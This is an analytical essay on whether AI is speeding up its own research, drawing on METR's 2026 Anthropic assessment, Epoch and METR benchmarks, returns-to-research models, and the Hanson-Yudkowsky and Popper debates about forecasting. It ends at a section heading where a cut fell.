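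Human performance still matters as a threshold for particular tasks. An employer can hand a task to a machine once the machine does it well enough without supervision, and a model that meets 65% or even 82% of the requirements has not reached that point. The intelligence explosion that Good described depends on machines reaching the thresholds in AI research. In Epoch's October test, models fell short on tasks that included designing informative experiments and interpreting their results.

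## Is AI progress holding its trend, speeding up or slowing down?

Researchers judge the pace of AI progress by estimating how fast companies increase the resources behind their systems and by testing what the systems can do. The resources have grown at a fairly steady rate for about a decade. Test results began to improve faster in 2024, and in November 2026 an outside investigation of Anthropic concluded that AI was probably speeding up AI development there.

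### Hardware, money and algorithms

Genewein and colleagues estimate roughly tenfold annual growth in effective compute. They multiply three factors to get 11.25, then round down because each factor is uncertain.

| Source of growth | Factor per year | Share of the total (on a log scale) |
|---|---|---|
| More computing power per dollar | 1.5 | 17% |
| More money spent on hardware | 2.5 | 38% |
| More efficient algorithms | 3 | 45% |
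| All three | 11.25 | 100% |

Only the trend in the first row, the one Kurzweil relied on, goes back six decades, and it supplies about a sixth of today's growth. The rest comes from spending and algorithms, whose trends are about ten years old. A newer estimate for modern models puts the gain from algorithms at sixfold a year, which would raise the total to 22.5-fold.

Effective compute is only an input. If each further step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, tenfold annual growth produces steady progress of one step a year. If ability rises in proportion to effective compute, it grows tenfold a year. Genewein and colleagues think either could happen, or anything in between, so tests are needed to find out how fast ability is growing.

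### The Epoch index

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale, much as Elo ratings let us compare chess players who have never played each other. Results from models tested on both a new benchmark and older ones are used to place the new benchmark on the scale.

In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best score had been rising about 14 points a year since September 2024, roughly twice the earlier rate. The change came when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Companies train these models largely by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for correct answers. Mantell and Stewart report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. One high score could be the start of a faster trend or an ordinary deviation from the old one.

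The speed-up may also be narrower than the index suggests. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. It found none on a test that gives models no outside tools, although it had only about a year of earlier data for that test. Companies have concentrated their reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, so faster progress on those tasks need not mean faster progress elsewhere.

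A more basic objection is that nobody knows how much improvement a point on such a scale represents. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that a claim of "exponential" progress needs a scale with equal units, like degrees on a thermometer, and that AI has no such scale. This makes it hard to know the shape of the curve, because stretching the top of the index would bend a straight line upwards, and compressing it would make the same line level off. The objection matters less when comparing two companies over the same range of scores.

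### Task length as a yardstick

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, tries to avoid the problem by measuring difficulty in human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time:

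p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time people need to do a task, b sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If b = 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take people a quarter of h.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish them several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, never solved another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The people METR times have no previous knowledge of the project, so they are comparable to a new hire or a freelancer.

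METR first estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons* reports that a revised set of tasks later gave growth of about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. In two years, a 16-hour horizon would grow to about 170 hours at the old rate and to 1,600 hours, most of a working year, at the new one.

By May 2026 METR was warning that it had too few long tasks to reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, was published on November 20. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

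The models did much worse when the work called for judgment. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Designing useful tests is ordinary work for an AI researcher, so this failure is directly relevant to whether AI can take over AI research.

The time a task takes people is an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each tenfold increase in human time adds the same difficulty for AI. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, while outside that range difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Part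 of the earlier growth in time horizons came from crossing this easy range, which models already past 30 minutes can't do again.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the extrapolated trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. An extrapolation gives the best models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its research work and 177 times Google's, which implies real horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. When Naam compares the same models, the gaps are still 33-fold and 41-fold. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted.

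This is some of the best evidence against reading METR's hours literally. But an 80% horizon is very sensitive to requests that no worker could satisfy, such as those with missing information. If b = 1 and 15% of requests are impossible, a model must succeed at 94% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall, which cuts its 80% horizon to a quarter of what it would be if every request were possible. If 19% are impossible, the horizon falls to a twentieth. So a large part of the gap could come from the messiness of real requests, which also holds back human employees. The slow growth is a bigger problem for the extrapolations, although four months is a short record.

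### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Public tests leave out the models that companies keep for their own use, and those models could be the first to speed up research. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data from August 12 to October 29 for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff held about fifteen interviews and examined benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. The team did not try the unreleased models.

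Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Their main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 (1.3 or 3 would not have been a surprise) |
| Index, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
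| Index, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Index, models from all developers | 1.4 |

The third row shows the uncertainty better than the interval in the second row. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the interval covers only errors in each model's score. The estimate changes much more with the assumed spread of difficulty among the benchmark tasks, and METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean there was almost no change in pace to explain.

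AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. The finding behind that report is narrower, since it concerns scores on tasks with clear right answers.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. It thought factors other than AI had played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the extra speed. If the index rose at 1.9 times the old rate, 80% of the additional 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

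Readers can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers go faster. METR says it took no payment. It could disclose where redactions affected its conclusions, and it acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal. The study is strong evidence of what well-informed outsiders came to believe, but weaker evidence of the cause.

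The estimate matters partly because Anthropic has promised to treat a doubling of the pace of progress due to AI as a warning threshold. Brinsa reports that in August the company publicly put the effect of AI below a factor of two, while the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just under two and called a higher figure plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. Reasonable analyses put the factor between 1.1 and 2.9, so nobody can measure it precisely enough to tell 1.9 from 2.

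### A feedback loop or a late arrival?

The blogger Nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread that now covers the METR study. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Anthropic's sped up by about the same factor, but not until late 2025. Nobody credited OpenAI's speedup to AI coding assistants, which were not good enough at the time. Anthropic's speedup could therefore be the same gain from reinforcement learning, arriving a year later.

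METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers fits this reading, since an industry that had already sped up in 2024 would show a smaller change in 2025. As alternative explanations, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

Gains from reinforcement learning could also run out. A company that uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount fiftyfold by shifting half of its training budget, but only once. After that, reinforcement learning compute grows no faster than the total budget. For this reason, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the growth of time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027.

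In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the public models alone fit a single jump in AI progress, at Anthropic's Claude Mythos, with the same trend before and after it. The newer, unreleased internal models do not fit that pattern, because they continue to improve at the faster rate. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted METR's graph and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits the data well. On that fit, progress has sped up, but by less than METR's headline figure.

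None of these patterns identifies the cause. Nostalgebraist's explanation predicts that Anthropic's new pace will hold steady, whereas a feedback loop should make it keep rising. One year of scores is too little data to tell a steady pace from a rising one.

Before developers teach a language model to reason, they train it to predict text. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the next word. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's perplexity results have broken from their trend, while the Epoch index and a similar index from METR have not. In a December 5 note, METR hypothesized that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning. If so, a model could predict text much better than its predecessor and still gain little on the tests.

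### How much faster are the researchers?

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but did not take part in the study, drew a larger conclusion from it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra argues that if total progress has doubled, AI must be speeding up researchers far more than twofold.

Cotra starts from the point that better algorithms are only one source of progress. In the three-factor estimate, doubling the pace would mean going from 11.25-fold growth a year to about 127-fold (11.25 × 11.25). If hardware and spending still contribute 3.75-fold, algorithms have to contribute about 34-fold instead of 3-fold, which is 3.2 times the old rate on a log scale. Cotra estimates this multiple at 2.5 to 3, and she widens the range to 2 to 3 because AI may not have caused all of the speed-up.

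Next, finding better algorithms takes computing power for experiments as well as labor. If the two matter equally, progress depends on the square root of each, so doubling or tripling the rate of progress through labor alone requires four to nine times as much labor. Finally, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new rate takes still more labor. Cotra settles on about ten times as much, as if every researcher had ten days to work for each day that passed.

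Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure in informal polls, saying that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. There is good reason for caution, because a team can become 12 times faster at the same mix of work only if less than a twelfth of that work stays at its old speed. If AI makes 80% of the work 20 times faster and the other 20% no faster, the whole job gets only about four times faster.

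Other measures of productivity are also flawed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were each contributing eight times as much code per day by the second quarter of 2026, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the real gain. METR's *Notes* include a study in which project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard test.

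A controlled trial would be better, but trials have become harder to run. METR found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers by 20% in early 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of the follow-up as unreliable. Many programmers had refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably excluded those who gained most from it. Cotra's tenfold figure therefore rests mainly on her model and on METR's estimate that progress has doubled.

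### When does research feed on itself?

More research does not necessarily produce faster progress. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared US productivity growth with the number of researchers and found that output per unit of research effort halves about every 13 years. The country therefore has to double its research effort that often to keep growth constant.

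AI might escape this pattern because, unlike earlier inventions, it could do the research itself. To see what that would take in a simple model, suppose that each doubling of the total research ever done on AI doubles the efficiency of AI systems r times. Suppose too that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, so that doubling its efficiency doubles the speed of research.

To double efficiency once more, the total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but the AI systems work twice as fast. The time it takes changes by a factor of

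2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

Growth is therefore exponential if r is 1 and hyperbolic if r is higher. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. The following table assumes the first doubling takes four months.

| r | Time for each doubling, relative to the last | Doublings in two years | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.85 | 13.6 | more than 12,000-fold |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 6 | 64-fold |
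| 0.7 | 1.35 | 3.8 | 14-fold |

A moderate difference in r thus separates an intelligence explosion from a gradual slowdown. Even the slowdown would bring a large improvement within two years.

r can stay above 1 even when research productivity is falling. Bloom and colleagues also found that keeping Moore's law going took 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s, which is about four doublings of effort. Over the same period the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, so r was around 5. For the economy as a whole, r was far lower. If productivity grows 1.5% a year, it rises by about 21% in the 13 years that research effort takes to double, which gives an r of about 0.3.

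Estimates for software lie between these extremes. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* (2024) estimated about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision. Davidson and Houlden's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025) used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for AI research, with a middle value of about 1.2. The middle value slightly favors an explosion, but the low end of the range implies a clear slowdown.

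The model also assumes that research needs only AI labor. If experiments matter as much as labor and the computing power for them stays fixed, doubling the efficiency of AI increases research effort only 1.4-fold, and r has to exceed 2 for an explosion. Under those conditions, with r = 1.3, each doubling would take about 1.2 times as long as the last. But more efficient algorithms also let many experiments run on less computing power, so the threshold for r is probably between 1 and 2.

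To judge how far the Anthropic study settles the matter, Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three steps: better AI supplies more research labor, the labor adds to total research effort, and the effort produces better AI. After the study, the first step seems much stronger to him than he had believed, and the third a little stronger. His view of the second changed only slightly. The study is evidence against the extreme position that more labor is almost useless without more computing power, but a shortage of computing power could still limit progress to several times today's pace. Davidson concludes that it "could still go either way".

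### The forecasts of November 2026

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reacted more strongly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Their methods give the following dates for the superhuman researcher.

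| What they extrapolate | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| AI's skill at choosing what to research | July or September 2027 |
| Effect of each index point on research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | late 2027 |
| Speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Their full model, given a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI | February 2027 |

The five dates agree well, but nearly all of them depend on METR's estimate, on data that Anthropic published about itself, or on both, so they are not independent evidence. If AI caused less of the speed-up than METR guessed, most of the dates would move later.

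The last row needs particular care because its predictions depend on an estimated speed-up of 1.7. Three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. To update the model, the forecasters kept only the simulated futures with such a speed-up, which are the ones in which AI improves fastest. This is the correct procedure if the 1.7 is right, but if it is partly a measurement error, the predicted dates will be too early. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May moves the predictions later.

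In the typical future that passes the filter, AI already matched the median researcher at choosing what to research by September 2026. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that none of the AI-designed tests was useful, and with the models' poor choices in Epoch's trial of its own staff's work.

Cotra's extrapolation is simpler and predicts even faster progress. She calculates that if AI that speeds up research keeps producing AI that speeds it up more, what she calls a naive projection leads to superintelligence within a year. This requires the feedback loop to keep strengthening at every step. Only nine months earlier, Thomas Kwa of METR had used a simplified version of the AI Futures Model to predict that AI would do 99% of AI research by about 2032. If one report can move a forecast by several years, the forecast's reliability depends on the quality of that report's measurements.

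### What could slow it down

Money is the easiest limit to calculate. Spending that grows 2.5-fold a year rises almost 100-fold in five years, so $500 billion a year would become about $49 trillion, a large part of the world's output. Mantell and Stewart report that the computing capacity added each quarter is still doubling every nine months, so the limit has not yet taken effect. If spending stopped growing but the other two factors kept their pace, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year instead of 11.25-fold. Algorithms might then improve more slowly too, because researchers' computing power for experiments would grow more slowly.

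A shortage of chip factories and power plants could limit AI progress before a shortage of investment does. If chips become 1.5 times as energy-efficient each year while total computing power grows 3.75-fold, electricity use still grows 2.5-fold a year. Forecasters who expect an explosion in AI progress usually expect it to begin in software, because a company can copy a better algorithm to all its computers in a day but needs years to build a factory or a power plant.

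A shortage of data may limit AI progress in fewer areas than once seemed likely. Companies cannot find ten times as much good human writing every year, but Genewein and colleagues think models could learn from their own attempts at tasks in simulations and in the real world. This works best where a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded. A shortage would then leave progress in mathematics and programming unaffected but slow it in work such as management, where results take months to appear and people disagree about how to score them.

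Experiments matter most for the next year or two. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but now try far more ideas with AI. An experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a long training run. Some improvements may also work only at large scale, so researchers could not discover them in small trials. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next twelve months, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific ones.

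Judgment matters more as experiments become easier to start, because an AI system with poor ideas can waste a data center's computing power, whereas a researcher with poor ideas wasted only days when programming was slow. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, although researchers described "signs of life". If that changes, the people who now choose the experiments will no longer set the pace of progress, and the value of r will matter far more.

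## Which past is AI comparable to, and can inventions be foreseen at all?

A few years of test scores can't show whether AI will speed up its own development, so forecasters who want to look further ahead compare AI with earlier breakthroughs. Their predictions depend heavily on which breakthroughs they choose. Statisticians call this the reference-class problem. A smoker who runs marathons belongs to the class of smokers and to the class of marathon runners, which have very different life expectancies. An insurer can solve the problem by finding enough marathon runners who smoke. Forecasters have no such group for AI, because nobody has yet seen a machine surpass its makers.

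### Electricity, farming or the first humans

In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) predicts that if AI resembles electricity or computing, progress will be steady, institutions will adapt slowly, and regulation will eventually catch up. In that case, machines will take over tasks, and people's jobs will reorganize around judgment and oversight. This forecast gives no dates or growth rates, so it is hard to prove wrong. But Makrehchi suggests some signs that the comparison is failing, such as AI systems that materially improve their own training without human oversight. According to METR, AI had not reached that point in autumn 2026.

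Hanson's comparison with the farming and industrial revolutions gives much more dramatic numbers. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he estimated in 2008 that each of these revolutions made the economy grow between 60 and 250 times as fast. The world economy was then doubling about every 15 years, so another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. (The article says a week to a month, which is shorter than its own ratios imply.)

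Even within this comparison, the predicted date of the next jump depends on which eras count. If only hunting and farming count, the jump is overdue. But Hanson also considered an earlier era, in which animal brains doubled in size 16 times before humans appeared. Comparing the industrial era with that one put the next jump at around 2075.

Yudkowsky prefers to compare AI with the evolution of human intelligence. He wrote in 2008 that human brains routinely outthink the evolution of whole species, although a species may weigh a million times as much as a brain. He expected a self-improving AI to gain a similar advantage over people. In a passage quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, he predicted that it could quickly produce technology that would take humans decades, probably including full-scale molecular nanotechnology.

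Makrehchi argues that history contains no true singularities, only rapid changes that institutions managed to absorb. His examples, from the invention of writing to the internet, all happened to human societies that survived to describe them, so his conclusion follows largely from his choice of examples. A longer list would include the arrival of humans, which other apes had no way to absorb.

### Hanson against Yudkowsky

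Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about these comparisons in blog posts from late 2008 that make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is slang for an AI that suddenly becomes enormously powerful by improving itself. By Hanson's account, they agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century. They disagreed most about whether a single AI would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning. Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

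Hanson relied on what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleague Dan Lovallo called the outside view, in which a forecaster looks at how similar cases turned out. A forecaster who takes the inside view works through the details of the case at hand. In *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson argued that people rely too much on the inside view because they forget how quickly errors accumulate in a detailed story.

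Hanson's own outside view was that pioneers had gained less of an advantage in each successive transition. The first successful form of life seems to have wiped out every trace of its rivals, while Britain started the industrial revolution but gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe. Hanson thought this was partly because people had become better at sharing information and more dependent on one another. He therefore expected only moderate inequality in the next transition, and "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world".

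He also offered the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart as a test case. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could show an audience of professionals the mouse, hypertext and videoconferencing. Engelbart had understood the most powerful invention of his century earlier and better than almost anyone, and he had a skilled team working on the right feedback loop. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few big ones.

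Yudkowsky found the comparison of Engelbart's mouse with a self-improving AI "flabbergasting". He thought Engelbart had failed because too little of what his team produced made the team itself more capable. One failed project is not enough evidence to choose between these explanations. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. AI seems to speed up its own development far more than Engelbart's tools did, as Yudkowsky would expect, but no single company has left the others behind.

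### What makes a comparison good?

Yudkowsky thought the outside view worked best for projects that resemble many earlier ones, where planners are usually too optimistic. He trusted detailed calculation where engineers can predict every part precisely, as with the path of a moon rocket. For something really new, he trusted neither method and thought its causes could support only loose conclusions, an approach he called the "weak inside view".

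His example was Moore's law, which depends on engineers who think at human speed. He argued that if minds a million times faster replaced them, progress ought to speed up, however long the old trend had lasted, but he would not say by how much.

For Yudkowsky, then, a good comparison is between things that work the same way. In *Whence Your Abstractions?*, he contrasted two ways of predicting that hemlock would kill Socrates: noticing that it has killed other people, and knowing how it acts on nerves and muscles, which would justify the prediction even if nobody had ever drunk it. He added that a forecaster who groups AI with farming and industry has already made assumptions about causes by deciding which features matter.

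Hanson instead argued in *Abstraction, Not Analogy* that a comparison is good if it uses the features that matter for the question at hand. A hammer and a mask may have similar textures and colors, which matters if we want to hang them on a wall but not if we want to know how hard they are to carry in a tool kit. For questions about sudden growth, he trusted concepts from economics because thousands of researchers had tested them on other cases over decades, whereas Yudkowsky's concepts were largely his own.

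Both standards are reasonable, but neither settles which class AI belongs in. Hanson's requires agreement about which features matter, and the two men disagreed about that. Yudkowsky's requires a theory of how intelligence grows, and he admitted that his theory was too weak to give numbers. Hanson wasn't especially confident either, and gave a 25 to 50 percent chance that his series of growth jumps would not continue roughly as before.

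Yudkowsky wondered which method had done better when the two disagreed, but found it hard to think of a past case. The atomic bomb is a good candidate. In 1939, anyone extrapolating from the slow improvement in chemical explosives would have missed a jump in explosive power that nuclear physicists had good reason to expect. But reasoning from causes is only as reliable as the theory behind it, as the history of superconductors shows.

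### Popper's argument and MacIntyre's wheel

The philosopher Karl Popper had a more basic objection to forecasts of this kind. In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, which *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes at length, he claimed to have refuted every theory that predicts history from scientific laws. His main target was Marxism, but the argument applies equally to Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns. It begins with three steps:

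1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. Therefore, nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper concluded that no scientific theory of historical development could serve as a basis for prediction. He defended the second step of his argument by saying that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow", because if we could, we would already know it today. He accepted that this was not a proof, but said he had constructed one elsewhere, showing that no scientist or calculating machine can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

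He also limited the conclusion, which still allows conditional predictions, such as an economist's claim about what will happen under certain conditions. It rules out predictions only to the extent that new knowledge affects the outcome, though new knowledge affects AI's future very heavily.

Alasdair MacIntyre, another philosopher, argued in a 1972 lecture, *The Sources of Unpredictability in Human Affairs*, that nobody can predict social life the way physicists predict physical events. In his 1981 book *After Virtue*, he illustrated Popper's point with the wheel. Someone in the Stone Age predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. A listener asks what a wheel is, and the forecaster describes the rim, the spokes and the hub. The forecaster has invented the wheel by describing it, so its invention can no longer be predicted.

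Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's second step is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means knowledge nobody has yet, nobody has it now. It doesn't follow that we can predict nothing about it. In the early twentieth century, some people predicted television without knowing how to make a television set.

The argument looks stronger than it is because its example is the wheel, which is so simple that describing it amounts to designing it. If the Stone Age forecaster had predicted only that one ox would someday pull a load that then took five, nobody could have built anything from that prediction, but it would still have been useful to anyone planning to trade in oxen.

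The history of nuclear weapons falls between these two cases. On September 11, 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. He did not know of an element in which it would work until the discovery of uranium fission in 1938 suggested one. In August 1939, six years before the first bomb, he and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons. Nobody could design one yet, but knowing the principle was enough to justify the warning.

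Moore's law is a clearer counterexample to Popper's second step. In 1975 Gordon Moore predicted how many transistors later chips would hold, before anyone had designed those chips. Farmer and Lafond tested price forecasts that also depended on improvements engineers had not yet made, and the errors were about as large as their formula predicted. Forecasters can therefore predict some effects of new knowledge without having that knowledge, at least for technologies that are already improving steadily.

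Popper and MacIntyre's argument is stronger when applied to methods, as the 2008 debate shows. Hanson expected computer copies of human brains to come before other kinds of machine intelligence. According to the review of the debate's predictions, he also admired Cyc, a project to type common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. In *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, Yudkowsky described building a neural network and expecting it to think because it resembled a brain as "science by voodoo doll". A later reader remarked that this had "aged poorly". Developers used neural networks to build the AI systems of the 2020s.

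According to the review, Hanson probably did a little better than Yudkowsky on such side predictions, though some ways of weighing them produce a tie. Their mistakes about method did little to weaken their shared expectation that machine intelligence would probably come within a century, but they do count against any date derived from the supposed method. Hanson partly derived one this way when he used trends in computing and brain scanning to guess that emulation would take two to six decades.

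### Are forecasts of smarter-than-human AI baseless?

In 2026, the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi made a version of Popper's argument in a video clip from the Institute for Future Studies in Stockholm. She called claims that AI is likely to become smarter than people by 2030 "completely baseless". She said they assume that machines will soon be able to build machines smarter than us, but that nobody can say exactly what operations this would take, since anyone who knew would already have built such a machine. She concluded that there is no rational basis for concern.

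Olle Häggström, a mathematician who also works at the institute, answered her in November in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* (Häggström, 2026). He objects that nothing in the argument is specific to AI. Nobody knows exactly how to build any technology that does not exist yet, so if we accepted the argument, we would have to ignore them all. It would discredit economists' forecasts of growth, because new technology drives most of that growth. It would also have justified Rutherford's dismissal of nuclear power and implied that the letter to Roosevelt was a mistake.

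This is a decisive objection to the argument as Hattiangadi stated it. Another problem is that the makers of modern AI do not specify its operations. They set up a training process that produces a network whose workings they only partly understand. Nobody could have written down in advance the operations that Claude would use to help prove the Riemann hypothesis. People can therefore build a machine that outdoes them at a task without first knowing how it will do so.

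Hattiangadi could still reasonably make the more modest claim that anyone who calls a machine generally smarter than people "likely by 2030" needs strong evidence. Szilard and Einstein had a physical theory that explained where the energy would come from, whereas nobody has a comparable theory of what would make a machine that smart. But the discussion would then have to turn to measurements of AI progress, and the lack of a blueprint would no longer settle the question.

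Häggström notes that her conclusion could mean either that the probability of smarter-than-human AI by 2030 is negligible or that we should ignore the possibility whatever its probability. He thinks the argument fails on either reading. He also warns that if we refuse to think about technologies before they exist, we are left with only trial and error. That approach has mostly worked well, because others could learn from a fatal plane crash, but a badly designed superintelligence might leave nobody to learn from it. This is a good reason to take even a small probability seriously, but it doesn't help us estimate the probability. For that, Häggström refers readers to technical studies of recursive self-improvement.

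### A dispute about facts or about history?

Fisher and Severini argue that technical facts play a smaller part in such disputes than the participants suppose. In their view, people who expect AI to transform society and people who doubt it mainly hold different beliefs about how history works. They reduce the disagreement to three questions:

1. Can something that is not alive be intelligent, and could we tell if it were?
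2. How far ahead does it make sense to forecast technology?
3. Will technological progress speed up, hold steady or stall?

They hold that science cannot prove an answer to any of these. That is too pessimistic, because evidence now answers parts of all three.

The first question combines two issues, what machines can do and whether they can understand anything. A forecast of AI's effects depends mostly on what they can do. The mathematical results of 2026 show that a machine can do work that recently required some of the best human minds, whether or not it understands that work as a person would. Philosophers such as John Searle doubt that a machine could ever really understand anything, and no test score will settle that.

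The economist Daron Acemoglu deliberately limited his estimate of AI's effects to the next ten years, while Kurzweil looked forty years ahead in 2005. Farmer and Lafond tested price forecasts for improving technologies and showed how quickly the errors grow over periods of up to 20 years. Nobody has a comparable test for forecasts about civilization as a whole, since there is only one history to check them against.

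For the third question, Fisher and Severini imagine a race between innovations and bottlenecks, the obstacles to further progress. They describe three possible worlds, depending on which grows faster. They give no way of counting either, but the model of AI research described earlier can serve as a rough substitute. In that model, r is the number of times AI's efficiency doubles when the total amount of research doubles.

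| World | Which grows faster | Rough equivalent in AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Stagnation | Bottlenecks | r below 1: each doubling takes longer than the last |
| Steady state | Neither | r equal to 1: every doubling takes the same time |
| Singularity | Innovations | r above 1: each doubling takes less time than the last |

Fisher and Severini's original scheme assigns Kurzweil's law to the singularity world, but the table shows that exponential growth matches the steady state, because its doubling time is constant.

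Researchers can estimate r, so evidence can at least partly answer the third question. The estimates for AI research range from 0.4 to 3.6, which is too wide a range to exclude any of the three worlds. Different parts of the economy may also be in different worlds, as the high r for chips and the low r for the whole US economy suggest.

The reaction to METR's study of Anthropic in November 2026 tests Fisher and Severini's main claim. Several forecasters moved their dates or changed their minds about particular steps in the feedback loop, which suggests they were not only defending a philosophy of history. But Cotra saw the beginning of a feedback loop in the same figures where Nostalgebraist saw a gain that other companies had already made. Fisher and Severini seem to be right here, since people with so few measurements naturally fall back on a general view of how technology develops. Better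 measurements should reduce this kind of disagreement, at least about the next few years.

They also point out that forecasts of AGI can influence whether it arrives. They write that if AGI does become inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was. For example, a company that expects a rival to build AGI by 2028 has a reason to spend more now, which makes an early date more likely.

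## How accurate have forecasts of AI been?

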